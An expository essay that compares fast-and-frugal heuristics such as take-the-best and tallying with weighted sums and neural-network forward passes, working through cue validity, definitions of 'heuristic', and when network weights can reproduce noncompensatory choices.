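# Are deep neural networks frugal? Learned policies compared with fast-and-frugal heuristics

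## Take-the-best, weighted sums and what a neural network computes

Fast-and-frugal heuristics are simple rules for deciding with a small part of the available information. Psychologists proposed them in the 1990s as models of how people judge and choose when time and knowledge are limited. The best known is take-the-best, which *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1996) tested against standard statistical methods. A person using take-the-best goes through the relevant facts from the most to the least reliable and decides by the first one on which the options differ.

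A deep neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an answer through many layers of multiplication and addition, using numerical settings learned from examples. AI researchers often describe what such a network has learned as a set of heuristics, although its arithmetic combines far more information than take-the-best uses. Whether the word fits depends on what heuristics and networks each compute.

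### Cues and cue validity

Take-the-best is a heuristic for judging which of two options has more of something, such as which of two cities has more inhabitants or which of two houses will sell for more. A cue is a piece of information about an option that helps predict the answer. In the simplest case it has two values, 1 if it points to a higher amount and 0 if it does not. A cue discriminates between the options when one has the value 1 and the other does not.

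Cue validity measures how far a cue deserves trust. Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues (2008), in *One-Reason Decision Making*, define it as

v = R / (R + W)

where R is the number of right answers that the cue gives on its own and W the number of wrong ones. Pairs of options that share the same cue value do not enter the formula, so a cue can have a high validity and still be of little use. Among large German cities, Gigerenzer and Goldstein found a validity of .87 for having a soccer team in the top league: where only one of two cities had such a team, that city was the larger in 87% of cases. This cue discriminated in 30% of all pairs. Being the national capital had a perfect validity of 1.00 but discriminated in only 2%.

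### Three ways to decide

*Modeling fast-and-frugal heuristics* (Wang, Luan and Gigerenzer, 2022) describes take-the-best as three rules. The search rule is to go through the cues in order of validity. The stopping rule is to stop at the first cue on which the options differ. The decision rule is to choose the option that this cue favours. If the options don't differ on any cue, the person guesses.

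Suppose four cues, listed from most to least valid, describe two options. Option A has the values (1,0,0,0) and option B has (0,1,1,1). The first cue discriminates between them, so take-the-best stops searching and picks A. A person following the rule looks at two of the eight cue values and never learns that B has the higher value on the other three cues.

Tallying counts the cues that favour each option and weights them all equally. Three cues favour B and one favours A, so tallying picks B. It requires knowing the direction of each cue but not how the cues rank.

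A weighted sum multiplies each cue by a weight that reflects its importance, adds the results and picks the option with the larger total. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, option A scores 4 and option B scores 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, so the weighted sum also picks B. The weights can be the cue validities, or they can come from multiple regression, which finds the weights that best fit a set of known cases and allows for overlap between the cues.

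The weighted sum and tallying are compensatory because weaker cues can together override a stronger one, as B's three lesser advantages do here. Take-the-best is noncompensatory because once the first cue has separated A from B, no combination of lower-ranked cues can reverse the choice. Gigerenzer and Goldstein give the example of a person in deep financial trouble who has two ways out, one of which involves killing someone, and for most people no sum of money would compensate for the killing.

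Tallying does not fit clearly into this scheme. Gigerenzer and Goldstein included it in their 1996 competition as one of the rivals to take-the-best that use and combine all the information. Wang and colleagues class it as a heuristic because it ignores differences in importance between cues. Their example is the "Keys to the White House", Allan Lichtman's method for forecasting American presidential elections. It consists of 13 true-or-false questions and predicts a win for the governing party if at least eight answers favour that party.

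Psychologists still treat these rules as the standard accounts of choice from several cues. Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, used all three as reference theories for a system of AI agents that designs experiments, runs them on people online and revises its theories based on the results. One of the resulting theories combines the three rules in a single formula by raising each cue's validity to a power that differs from person to person. A power near 0 makes the weights nearly equal, which gives tallying. A power of 1 gives the ordinary weighted sum, and a large power gives the most valid cue so much weight that the choices match those of take-the-best. In the example, squaring the weights 4, 3, 2 and 1 gives 16, 9, 4 and 1, so option A now wins by 16 to 14.

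### The city-size task

Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested take-the-best by computer simulation on the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. The task was to name the larger city in each of the 3,403 possible pairs. The nine cues included whether the city was a state capital, whether it had a university and whether it lay on the Intercity railway line. Because real people know only some of these facts, the simulated contestants recognised anywhere from none to all of the cities, and knew between 0% and 100% of the cue values for the cities they recognised. There were 500 contestants for each combination of recognition and cue knowledge, and each contestant answered every pair.

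This version of take-the-best began with an extra step, in which a contestant who recognised only one of the two cities chose that one. Gigerenzer and Goldstein set the simulation so that this step was right about 80% of the time, a figure they took from a survey of 26 students in Chicago. The competing methods treated recognition as a tenth cue.

Ten cues for each of two cities make 20 cue values. Take-the-best looked up 5.9 of them on average, or about three cues per decision, while its competitors always looked up all 20. Averaged over all states of knowledge, take-the-best was right in 65.8% of pairs, compared with 65.8% for weighted tallying, 65.7% for multiple regression and 65.6% for plain tallying. Two other linear methods, which also counted negative facts against a city, reached only about 62%. They often chose a city that the contestant had never heard of over a familiar one with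 many known negatives, and the gap closed when Gigerenzer and Goldstein added the recognition step to them.

The near-tie is weaker evidence than it may seem. Much of the accuracy came from recognition, since a contestant who knew half of the cities by name and no other facts could score 65%. The simulation also tested the regression on the same cities used to set its weights. The experiment therefore measured how well each method fits known cases, and a method that does this well can still predict new cases badly.

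### The contest over 20 data sets

Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein addressed this problem in 1999 with a competition across 20 data sets. According to Gigerenzer and colleagues, the sets contained 11 to 395 objects and 3 to 19 cues. The quantities to predict included house prices, professors' salaries, rainfall, obesity at age 18 and drop-out rates in Chicago high schools. All the objects were familiar, so recognition played no part.

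Gigerenzer and colleagues explain take-the-best with data on 50 American cities, using it to pick which of two cities had more homeless people per million inhabitants. They worked out the validity of six cues from a random half of the cities, then applied the resulting order to pairs from the other half. Rent control was the most valid cue, at .90, followed by a low vacancy rate and a warm climate. Los Angeles had rent control and Chicago did not, so take-the-best correctly picks Los Angeles after one cue. Chicago and New Orleans both lacked rent control, so the rule moves to the vacancy rate and correctly picks Chicago. Los Angeles and New York had the same values on the first five cues, so the rule uses the sixth, the supply of public housing, and correctly picks Los Angeles. It wrongly picks New York over Chicago because only New York had rent control.

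*Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart* (Todd and Gigerenzer, 2000) reports the averages over all 20 data sets, which had a mean of 7.7 cues. The competition included take-the-best, regression, Dawes's rule and Minimalist. Dawes's rule is a form of tallying that subtracts the number of cues against an option from the number for it. Minimalist works like take-the-best but goes through the cues in random order.

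| Rule | Cues looked up | Correct on known cases | Correct on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Dawes's rule (tallying) | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression was the most accurate method on the cases used to fit its weights, but its accuracy fell by nine percentage points on new cases. Take-the-best lost only four points and was more accurate on the new cases. The usual explanation is that a method with many adjustable weights also fits chance patterns in a small sample. More training data can reverse the result. In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, Parpart, Jones and Love found that take-the-best beat regression on the house-price data after 20 training cases but did worse after 100.

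The figure of 2.4 counts the cues that take-the-best looks up when making a decision. Only one of them determines the choice, since the others are ties. The figure leaves out the work of learning to rank the cues by validity, which requires the values of every cue across the training cases. Take-the-best is frugal in look-ups, but the contest did not measure how frugal it is with training data.

### What happens in a forward pass

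A forward pass is the calculation that turns a neural network's input into an output. The input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each point in a picture. The first layer consists of many small units. Each unit multiplies every input by a separate weight, adds the products and passes the total through a fixed function, which in many networks replaces any negative total with zero. The results are features, which are properties of the input that the network represents internally. The next layer computes further features from these. The final layer has a separate set of weights for each possible answer. It multiplies the features by those weights and adds the products to give each answer a score, and the answer with the highest score ranks first. Training sets the weights beforehand by changing them in small steps that reduce the errors on examples, and they stay fixed during an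 ordinary forward pass.

Chater, Oaksford and colleagues (2003), in *Fast, frugal, and rational*, gave the city-size task to a neural network and coded each pair of cities as a list of differences between their cue values. The pair A and B becomes (1,−1,−1,−1), where 1 means that A has the higher value on a cue and −1 means that B does. A single-layer network with the weights 4, 3, 2 and 1 computes 4 − 3 − 2 − 1 = −2. The negative total favours B by two points, the same margin as before. A weighted sum is therefore a very small neural network, and Chater and colleagues note that multiple regression is closely related mathematically to the single-layer perceptron, an early type of network.

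Further layers let the effect of one cue depend on another. For example, a network could have two features between the input and the final layer. The first is 1 if A leads on the first cue, and otherwise 0. The second is 1 if B leads on both the second and the third cue, and otherwise 0. The final layer gives A 4 points for the first feature and B 5 points for the second. For the pair in the example, both features are 1, and B wins by 5 to 4. If the options were tied on the third cue, the second feature would be 0 and A would win by 4 to 0. The third cue is therefore worth 5 points or nothing, depending on the second cue, whereas in a plain weighted sum it is always worth 2. The final layer still computes a weighted sum, but of features, which can represent combinations of cues.

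The network that Chater and colleagues trained on the city-size task had one such intermediate layer and only nine inputs. They compared it with take-the-best and several other learning methods and concluded that take-the-best did well, though not noticeably better than the rest. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, object that the scoring included pairs from the training set, which favours flexible methods. They report that a reanalysis with separate test cases put take-the-best ahead of all its rivals, whatever the amount of training. Both analyses compared accuracy on a problem with nine cues. A large language model predicts the next piece of a text from what may be many thousands of preceding words, and its final layer computes the score of each possible continuation as a sum over thousands of internal numbers.

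### The argument against the label

The contrast between take-the-best and a network of this size suggests an argument:

1. Heuristics decide from few cues and do not trade them off against each other.
2. Trained neural networks weigh thousands of cues and do trade them off, so that many small considerations can outweigh a large one.
3. It is therefore a confusion to call the policies that networks learn heuristics. (A policy is the mapping from situations to actions or outputs that a trained system has learned.)

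Much of this contrast goes back to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, who set take-the-best apart from neural networks that are "compensatory in nature". They used the contrast to distinguish rival models of human inference, so applying it to the policies of AI systems extends it beyond their original use.

The claim that heuristics use few cues and make no trade-offs is true of take-the-best but not of tallying, which looked up all the available cues in the 1999 contest, an average of 7.7, and which lets B's three weaker cues outweigh A's strong one. Anyone who accepts tallying as a heuristic, as Wang and colleagues do, must therefore reject the claim as a description of all heuristics. The argument also depends on defining heuristics by these two properties, and other fields define the word differently.

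The claim about networks confuses what a network can compute with what it has learned to compute. Addition in the final layer makes trade-offs possible, but the weights determine whether they ever change an answer. Gigerenzer and Brighton point out that practically all models of inductive inference, including neural networks, can reproduce any pattern of answers that take-the-best gives. For example, the single-layer network above favours B with the weights 4, 3, 2 and 1. With the squared weights 16, 9, 4 and 1, it computes 16 − 9 − 4 − 1 = 2 and favours A, as take-the-best does, even though all four cues enter the sum. Counting the numbers that go into a forward pass cannot distinguish these two cases. Telling them apart requires testing the trained network on cases where one strong cue favours one option and several weaker cues favour the other.

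## What different fields mean by a heuristic

Psychologists and computer scientists use at least five definitions of a heuristic, which differ in what a neural network would have to do to qualify. None of them rules out trade-offs between cues, though the argument against calling neural networks heuristics starts from the claim that heuristics use few cues and do not trade them off.

### Ignoring part of the information

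*Heuristic Decision Making* (Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier, 2011) defines a heuristic as a strategy that ignores part of the information in order to decide faster, more frugally or more accurately than more complex methods.

A rule can ignore information in several ways. Todd and Gigerenzer describe a decision tree that sorts heart attack patients into high and low risk with at most three yes-or-no questions, including whether the patient is older than 62.5. A doctor using the tree ignores most of the available measurements, ignores how far the patient's age is from the cut-off, and never adds the answers together.

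Tallying ignores only how important each cue is. Lichtman's election forecast predicts that a party will win if any eight of 13 answers are favourable, even if the party fails the questions on economic growth and scandals. The forecaster can stop after eight favourable or six unfavourable answers, but a close race requires all 13. Tallying is therefore a fast-and-frugal heuristic that may use every cue and lets cues offset one another, so the first premise is too strong. Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier classify such rules as "trade-off heuristics".

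Critics have sometimes described the fast-and-frugal approach more narrowly. In *Not so fast! (and not so frugal!)*, a 2003 article on recognition, Oppenheimer interpreted it as claiming that people use noncompensatory strategies and consider only one cue. That description fits take-the-best but leaves out tallying.

Using few cues and ruling out trade-offs between them are separate properties. Gigerenzer (2023), in *Psychological AI*, describes a simple rule for predicting whether a defendant will fail to appear in court. It uses only two of 64 recorded features, age and earlier failures to appear, but matched machine-learning models that used all 64. Each feature contributes at most 3 points, and a judge following the rule sets bail if the total exceeds 3.5. A 25-year-old with one earlier failure to appear gets 2 points for each feature, so the judge sets bail. A 40-year-old with the same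 record gets only 1 point for age and, with a total of 3, is released without bail. A high score on one feature can therefore make up for a low score on the other.

Satisficing, a strategy the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon described in the 1950s, has the opposite combination. A person who satisfices accepts the first option that meets a set standard instead of looking for the best. *Heuristics Made Easy* (Shah and Oppenheimer, 2008) discusses a version in which the person sets a minimum for every cue. Someone looking for a flat might check ten facts about each one, but a low rent can't make up for a commute that is too long.

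### Disregarding irrelevant variation

A well-trained network that names the animal in a photograph outputs "dog" wherever the dog stands and whatever the light, so it could seem to ignore information about position and brightness.

This differs from take-the-best in two ways. The network takes in every point of the photograph, whereas a person using take-the-best stops at the first discriminating cue and never looks at the rest. The network also discards information that doesn't help identify a dog, such as its position in the picture, while the cues that take-the-best skips do help predict the answer.

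If discarding irrelevant detail were enough to make a procedure a heuristic, almost any procedure would be one, except those whose output preserves every detail of the input. Averaging a hundred measurements would count, because it discards their order. So would the method of a perfect reasoner with unlimited time, who would also ignore the dog's position.

Tallying raises a similar difficulty because it weights all cues equally. If ignoring differences in importance makes a rule a heuristic, then a plain weighted sum could count as one too, because it ignores how cues interact. Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier compare heuristics with "more complex methods", so whether a method counts as a heuristic depends on what it is compared with. Multiple regression was the complex method in the test on 20 data sets, but it is simple compared with a deep network.

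A stricter definition would require a heuristic to leave out information that helps predict the answer. Researchers can test for this by changing a cue of known validity and seeing whether the choice ever changes. Under take-the-best, once a cue has separated the options, changing lower-ranked cues does not affect the choice. Under tallying, replacing an important advantage with a trivial one does not change the count. A network might behave like either heuristic or neither, depending on its weights.

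### Answering an easier question

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made the word familiar in psychology in the 1970s. *Judgment under Uncertainty*, by Kahneman, Slovic and Tversky, reports, for example, that people asked how likely someone is to belong to a certain profession typically answer by representativeness, judging how closely the person resembles a typical member. Kahneman and Shane Frederick later called the general pattern attribute substitution, in which someone faced with a hard question answers an easier one instead.

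Gigerenzer's personal history *The rationality wars* (2024) describes a dispute between three research programmes. The first took logic and probability theory as the model of rational decision-making. Kahneman and Tversky, who began the second, accepted that standard and blamed people's departures from it on flaws in the mind. Gigerenzer's group, the third, judged heuristics by how well they work in a given environment. The word "heuristic" can therefore suggest an error to some readers and an efficient method to others.

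A network would fit the idea of substitution if it computed something easier than what its users wanted to know and gave that as the answer. For example, if a network were trained to detect a disease in X-rays, and some of them came from a hospital with unusually sick patients, it might learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease.

Shah and Oppenheimer want strong evidence for any claim of substitution, showing that the substitute is the only cue behind the judgement and is easier to assess than the original question. They apply this standard to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's proposal that people use a moral heuristic of punishing betrayals of trust. About two thirds of participants punished betrayals, but the research had not tested whether they were judging betrayal in place of immorality. People also rate things they like as more familiar, but liking accounts for only a modest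 part of the variation in those ratings.

To meet this standard for the X-ray network, we would have to show that the diagnosis follows the hospital even when the lungs suggest a different one. If the hospital only shifts the score a little, it is one cue among many. Ease is harder to establish, because an ordinary forward pass takes the same number of operations whichever property the network has learned to compute. Recognising the hospital might be easier only in the sense that the network can learn to do it from fewer examples.

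Substitution can also involve many cues. People may decide how severely to punish a crime by how outraged they feel, but their outrage depends on who was hurt and how badly. Shah and Oppenheimer still count outrage as one basic cue because people form such reactions routinely. They do not make the same allowance for a "utility heuristic", in which a person works out the total value of each option and then compares the totals. The comparison uses one number per option, but calculating that number takes many cues. The same objection applies to calling a network a one-cue decision-maker because it chooses the answer with the highest final score.

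### Saving effort

Shah and Oppenheimer define heuristics as methods that reduce effort. They divide the weighted-sum method into five tasks: finding all the cues, retrieving their values, assessing their importance, combining them, and comparing all the options. A heuristic makes at least one of these tasks easier.

Take-the-best reduces the number of cues to examine and avoids combining them. Tallying simplifies the weights but can leave the other tasks unchanged, and Shah and Oppenheimer call it "virtually identical" to the weighted sum apart from its equal weights. They say that all noncompensatory heuristics save effort by combining less information or none, so under their definition, refusing trade-offs is one of several ways a strategy can qualify as a heuristic.

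The definition is awkward to apply to networks because its benchmark, the weighted sum, is the kind of arithmetic that their layers perform. A single-layer network with a different weight for each cue computes the full sum and saves no computation. If training made all the weights equal, the network would make the same choices as a person who tallies, but it would still perform one multiplication per cue. The network with weights of 16, 9, 4 and 1, which makes the same choices as take-the-best, also saves no computation.

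Effort therefore depends on how a system reaches its answers, and two systems with the same policy can use different amounts of it. Showing that a network makes the same choices as a heuristic does not establish that the network saves effort.

Whether a method counts as a heuristic also depends on what it is compared with. A chess network that scores a position in one forward pass does far less work than a program that plays out every possible continuation. Shah and Oppenheimer use the weighted sum as their starting point. They acknowledge that some readers may find this arbitrary, but argue that the weighted sum is the traditional standard for rational choice and the most accurate of the common decision rules.

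### A guide without a guarantee

In artificial intelligence, a heuristic is a method that often helps to solve a problem but is not guaranteed to. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon used the word this way in the 1950s for the methods in the Logic Theorist, their program for proving theorems. Simon later included effort in his definition, which Shah and Oppenheimer quote as "methods for arriving at satisfactory solutions with modest amounts of computation".

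Games illustrate why programs need such methods. The rules of chess are completely known, but no computer can work through every possible game. A chess program instead looks some moves ahead and then estimates which side is better off. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), the mathematician Claude Shannon suggested a scoring function for this estimate. Its main terms are

score = 200(K − K′) + 9(Q − Q′) + 5(R − R′) + 3(B − B′ + N − N′) + (P − P′)

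The letters stand for the numbers of White's kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns, and the primed letters for Black's. Smaller terms cover weak pawns and freedom of movement.

Suppose White has a queen, Black has two rooks, and the sides are otherwise equal. If a queen counts as 9 and a rook as 5, the score is 9 − 10 = −1, which slightly favours Black. A player who used take-the-best and checked the pieces from most to least valuable would stop at the queen and favour White. The scoring function is a heuristic in the AI sense, but it is also a weighted sum, the kind of rule that psychologists contrast with take-the-best.

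In the formula, no amount of material can compensate for losing the king, because the king is worth 200 points and all of a side's other pieces total 39 at the start. A single scoring function can therefore allow trade-offs among all cues but one.

Some of these functions were learned. Arthur Samuel's checkers program, described in 1959, adjusted the weights of its scoring function by playing against another version of itself. Gigerenzer also uses the AI sense when he writes that chess experts tuned the "evaluation heuristics" of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, began scoring positions with a neural network in 2020 and later dropped its hand-written function. The network also scores positions, as the hand-written function did, so its output is a heuristic in this sense too, however many features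 it combines.

Lee (2022), in *What Can Deep Neural Networks Teach Us About Embodied Bounded Rationality*, instead treats heuristics as approximations whose steps people can explain, and says that they led to amateurish play in the board game Go. He compares the networks in AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players, to intuition, because their output doesn't come from a series of logical steps about Go. But AlphaGo also used its networks to guide a search through possible moves, which is a typical use of a heuristic in the AI sense.

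Almost any trained network meets this definition, because it gives useful answers that may be wrong. The definition doesn't limit the number of cues or the complexity of the rule.

### A narrow rule instead of a general algorithm

Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of networks, often use "heuristic" for a narrow rule tied to a pattern in the input, such as a unit in a language model that becomes active when the answer to a sum lies in a certain range. They contrast it with a general algorithm, such as the column-by-column addition taught in school. Writers on AI risk make a looser contrast between learned habits and the pursuit of a goal.

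To find a heuristic of the narrow kind, a researcher has to identify the pattern that triggers the rule, show how the rule affects the output, and provide evidence that the rule stops helping outside that pattern. A network may contain thousands of such rules and add up their effects, so a network that uses heuristics in this sense can still use many cues and trade them off against each other.

If a heuristic is a narrow rule, take-the-best is a poor example of one. Gigerenzer and Goldstein call it an algorithm, and the same three steps apply to house prices, rainfall and school drop-out rates, with only the cues and their order changing. Finding that a network relies on many narrow rules would therefore not be evidence that it decides as take-the-best does.

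### Gigerenzer on deep learning

In Behavioral Scientist's *Staying Smart in a Smart World*, an interview about his 2022 book, Gigerenzer calls a deep network "basically a sophisticated version of a regression technique". He concludes that it will never become superintelligent, just as a car with millions of horsepower is still a car. The comparison identifies the type of calculation but does not show what a very large calculation of that type can achieve.

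His 2023 article is more specific about where complex methods succeed. Under what he calls the stable-world principle, they work best on well-defined, stable problems with plenty of data, such as chess and Go. Simple heuristics are more useful where conditions can change unexpectedly. His main example is Google Flu Trends, which used search queries to estimate the share of doctor visits related to flu. Between 2007 and 2015 its average error was 20%, compared with 9% for a rule that repeated the most recent week's figure.

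Google's system was not a deep network, so this is only indirect evidence about deep learning. Gigerenzer also reports a comparison that included a neural network designed for time series. The network did not beat the one-week rule at forecasting one or two weeks ahead, but it gave the best predictions at three to four weeks. Even for an unstable quantity like flu, the better method depended on how far ahead the forecast was.

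Gigerenzer also co-wrote a 2025 article that is more favourable to complexity, *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, with Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues. They conclude that complex models are sometimes essential to scientific progress. They also distinguish two kinds of simplicity. A model can have few meaningful parts, such as causes or variables, or it can have little flexibility to fit different patterns of data. Lichtman's forecast has many parts (13 questions) but little flexibility, because it has no weights to adjust. An untrained deep network has many parts and can fit a vast range of patterns.

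Dubova and colleagues note that it is often unclear whether to judge a model before or after fitting it to data. This matters for Gigerenzer's comparison with regression. An untrained network is a flexible method for finding a policy, but the policy it learns may be simple or complicated. Gigerenzer describes the method accurately, but his description doesn't establish whether a particular trained network follows a heuristic.

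### Whether the label excludes anything

"Heuristic" has so many definitions that researchers can call almost any process fast and frugal after the fact. Shah and Oppenheimer complain that the word has become vague enough to describe anything. The network that names animals could qualify under several definitions. It ignores the light, takes less work than comparing the photograph with every known picture of a dog, and is sometimes wrong. If any one of these facts is enough, no discovery about the network could count against the label.

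Psychologists have made similar complaints about particular heuristics. Wang and colleagues object to "one-word heuristics" such as availability, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, because the name does not specify how people search for information, when they stop searching or how they then decide. Shah and Oppenheimer list heuristics proposed in marketing research, including ones based on price, scarcity and country of origin. They argue that many of these only identify a cue that people use when it is present, without showing that using it saves effort.

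Even a precise description of a heuristic may fit two different processes. Shah and Oppenheimer discuss an equality heuristic for dividing $100 between two people. Someone using it might discard very unequal splits at the start, or might consider every split and give equality a large weight. The first process involves examining fewer options and the second involves a trade-off, but both can lead to the same division, so the final choice alone does not show which one the person used.

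Take-the-best makes predictions precise enough to be proved wrong, provided that researchers commit to the rule in advance. In the earlier four-cue example, take-the-best predicts A and tallying predicts B, so a researcher who picks the rule after seeing the choice can explain either one. If the researcher instead claims in advance that a network uses take-the-best with that cue order, the claim is wrong if the network picks B.

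## When cues trade off, in formulas, in people and in networks

When cues are ranked from most to least valid, a decision rule is noncompensatory for that ranking if, in every possible pair of options, it picks the option favoured by the highest-ranked cue on which the options differ. It is compensatory if lower-ranked cues reverse that choice in at least one pair. These definitions depend only on the choices made, not on how many cues the decider reads, in what order, or whether the decider adds anything up.

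A weighted sum can therefore be compensatory or noncompensatory. In the earlier example, with options A (1,0,0,0) and B (0,1,1,1), it was compensatory with the weights 4, 3, 2 and 1 and noncompensatory with their squares.

To test for compensation, a researcher can take a pair in which the top cue favours A, change the lower-ranked cues in B's favour and see whether the choice switches to B. For a weighted sum of yes/no cues, the hardest case for A is the one in which every lower-ranked cue favours B, so testing one pair per cue is enough. A network in which cues interact is harder to test. In the small two-layer network described earlier, changing only the second or only the third cue in B's favour does not switch the choice, but changing both does.

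Once the top cue favours A, each remaining cue can favour A, favour B or be tied. That makes 27 cases to check with four cues and 19,683 with ten. A network that chooses B in any of these cases is compensatory, but finding no such reversal in a sample of them does not prove that it is noncompensatory.

### When a weighted sum matches take-the-best

The psychologists Laura Martignon and Ulrich Hoffrage worked out when a weighted sum always chooses as take-the-best does. The cues must have the values 0 and 1, the weights must follow the same order as the validities, and each weight must exceed the sum of all lower ones:

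w₁ > w₂ + w₃ + … + wₙ, w₂ > w₃ + … + wₙ, and so on down the ranking

Cues on which the options tie add nothing to the difference between the two totals. The first discriminating cue adds its full weight to one side. The remaining cues can add at most the sum of their weights to the other side. That sum is smaller, so the option that leads on the first discriminating cue always wins. Conversely, if some cue's weight is smaller than the sum of the lower ones, and that cue favours one option while all the lower cues favour the other, the option favoured by the lower cues wins.

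The weights 8, 4, 2 and 1 meet the condition, because 8 > 7, 4 > 3 and 2 > 1. Option A scores 8 and option B scores 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, so A wins by one point. The weights 4, 3, 2 and 1 fail at the first step, because 4 is less than 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. Gigerenzer and colleagues conclude that no weighted sum can predict more accurately than take-the-best when the cues have noncompensatory weights.

### More levels and more cues

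The condition is harder to meet when cues have more than two values. If each cue is coded as 0 (low), 1 (medium) or 2 (high), an option can lead by one step on the top cue and trail by two on all the others, so each weight must exceed twice the sum of the lower ones. With the weights 8, 4, 2 and 1, an option with the values (1,0,0,0) loses to (0,2,2,2), 8 to 14. With the weights 27, 9, 3 and 1, it wins 27 to 26.

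| Values per cue | Each weight must exceed | Smallest whole-number weights for four cues |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | the sum of the lower weights | 8, 4, 2, 1 |
| 3 | twice the sum | 27, 9, 3, 1 |
| 256, as for brightness in a digital photograph | 255 times the sum | 16,777,216, 65,536, 256, 1 |
| Continuous | no finite weight is enough | none |

With continuous cues, a lead on the top cue can be arbitrarily small. If the top cue has a weight of a million and the second cue has a weight of 1, a lead of one ten-millionth on the top cue adds only 0.1, so a lead of one unit on the second cue outweighs it. Gigerenzer and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of homelessness by splitting each numerical cue at its median to make it a yes/no cue.

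Take-the-best is hard to reproduce with a weighted sum when there are many cues, even if each has only two values, because with the smallest whole-number weights that work, the largest weight doubles with each additional cue. For 2,048 yes/no features, a plausible number for the final layer of a language model, the largest weight must be 2²⁰⁴⁷ times the smallest, or about 10⁶¹⁶ times. The largest 32-bit floating-point number is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so a single weighted sum in that format cannot reproduce take-the-best over so many features.

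This rules out a strict ranking of all 2,048 features, but one feature can easily dominate the rest. A feature with a weight of 2,048 outweighs 2,047 others with a weight of 1 each, and those others still trade off against each other. Shannon's chess formula has this structure, with the king as the dominant feature.

### How a network can let one cue decide

Enormous weights are necessary only when a single sum must make the whole decision. The weights 8, 4, 2 and 1 are the place values of binary numbers, so applying take-the-best to A and B is the same as finding the larger of the binary numbers 1000 (eight) and 0111 (seven). Jehoshua Bruck and K. Y. Siu showed that a single weighted sum can make this comparison only with weights that grow exponentially with the number of digits. *Explicit Constructions of Depth-2 Majority Circuits for Comparison and Addition*, by Alon and Bruck, then gave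 a two-layer network that makes the comparison with every weight equal to +1 or −1. Each unit outputs only the sign of its total, and the number of units grows as a power of the number of digits, which is far slower than exponential growth.

If the network can have more layers, a simpler construction uses saturation. A unit saturates when further input no longer changes its output. Suppose a unit takes the differences between the options on two neighbouring cues, doubles the first, adds the second and cuts the result off at 1 and −1. If the first cue favours A, the total is at least 2 − 1 = 1, so the output is 1 whatever the second difference is. If the options tie on the first cue, the output equals the second difference.

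The four differences between A and B are (1,−1,−1,−1). One unit turns the first two into 1, and another turns the last two into −1. A unit in the next layer doubles the 1, adds the −1 and outputs 1, so the network chooses A. Each layer halves the number of values, so a network with 11 layers and no weight larger than 2 can apply take-the-best to 2,048 yes/no cues.

Gating achieves the same result by switching off some units. When the options differ on the first cue, one unit can push the totals of the units that handle lower-ranked cues below zero. In a network that replaces negative totals with zero, those units then contribute nothing. When the options tie on the first cue, the gate stays open and the second cue counts in full.

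Language models can also do this with attention, the operation most of them use to draw on earlier parts of a text. Attention computes a score for each item, gives the item a weight proportional to e raised to that score, and takes a weighted average. Scores that fall in steps of about 0.69 produce weights in the ratio 8:4:2:1, because e to the power 0.69 is about 2. With steps of 3, each weight is about 20 times the next. If cues on which the options tie also get very low scores, the first discriminating cue gets at least about 95% of the weight, wherever it ranks.

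Continuous cues remain a problem for all these devices. When two options are tied on the top cue, giving one of them even a tiny lead can reverse take-the-best's choice. The output of a network made of continuous operations changes only slightly when its input changes by a small enough amount. Such a network can therefore approximate take-the-best on continuous cues but cannot match it exactly, and it makes errors when the lead on the top cue is tiny.

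All this assumes that each cue points in a fixed direction. Some cues don't, such as the two switches of a staircase light. The light is on if exactly one switch is up, so whether raising a switch turns it on or off depends on the other switch. Hoffrage, Garcia-Retamero and Czienskowski (2005), in *The Robustness of the Take The Best Configural Heuristic*, simulated decisions in which pairs of cues worked this way. No set of weights on the separate cues can solve such a problem, and take-the-best did no better than chance on new cases. A version that added a few relevant combinations to its list of cues did much better, and it still based each decision on a single reason.

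Hoffrage and colleagues supplied those combinations in advance, assuming that a person would know which cues act together. A version that considered every possible pair scored higher on the training cases but lower on new ones, because it had picked up combinations that were valid only by chance. A network's intermediate features can also represent combinations of cues. A single feature might therefore determine the network's output even though the inputs to that feature trade off against each other, so anyone who calls a network noncompensatory has to specify which cues or features they mean.

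Whether training produces such weights is a separate question, which experiments on language models' choices can help to answer.

### How often real data are noncompensatory

Gigerenzer and colleagues found noncompensatory weights in 4 of the 20 data sets from the 1999 contest. In *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, Şimşek examined 51 data sets, including those 20, from fields such as medicine, sport and transport, with between 3 and 21 cues each. Şimşek fitted weighted sums of yes/no versions of the cues to many different training samples from each data set, and calculated the share of sums with noncompensatory weights. This share averaged 17% across the data sets, with a median of 0, and was below 1% in 32 of the 51.

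Yet the weaker cues seldom changed a choice. Şimşek compared each weighted sum with a rule that checks the cues from largest weight to smallest and decides by the first one that differs between the two options. This is take-the-best with the cues ordered by weight instead of validity. In the median data set, the two methods agreed on 96% of pairs with yes/no cues and on 85% with the original numerical cues. The lowest figures in any data set were 77% and 49%.

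Much of this agreement comes from easy pairs. In about half of the pairs with yes/no cues, one option was at least as good as the other on every cue. Any rule that gets the direction of the cues right will agree with the weighted sum on these pairs, except when it has to guess between identical options.

A weaker relation called cumulative dominance covered 87% of pairs. Şimşek illustrates it with two piles of coins. The first has 6 one-dollar, 4 fifty-cent and 2 ten-cent coins, and the second has 3, 5 and 1. The second pile has more fifty-cent coins, but the first has more coins at every step of a running count that starts with the most valuable: 6 against 3, then 10 against 8, then 12 against 9. The first pile must therefore be worth more even if the coin values change, as long as they stay positive and in the same order.

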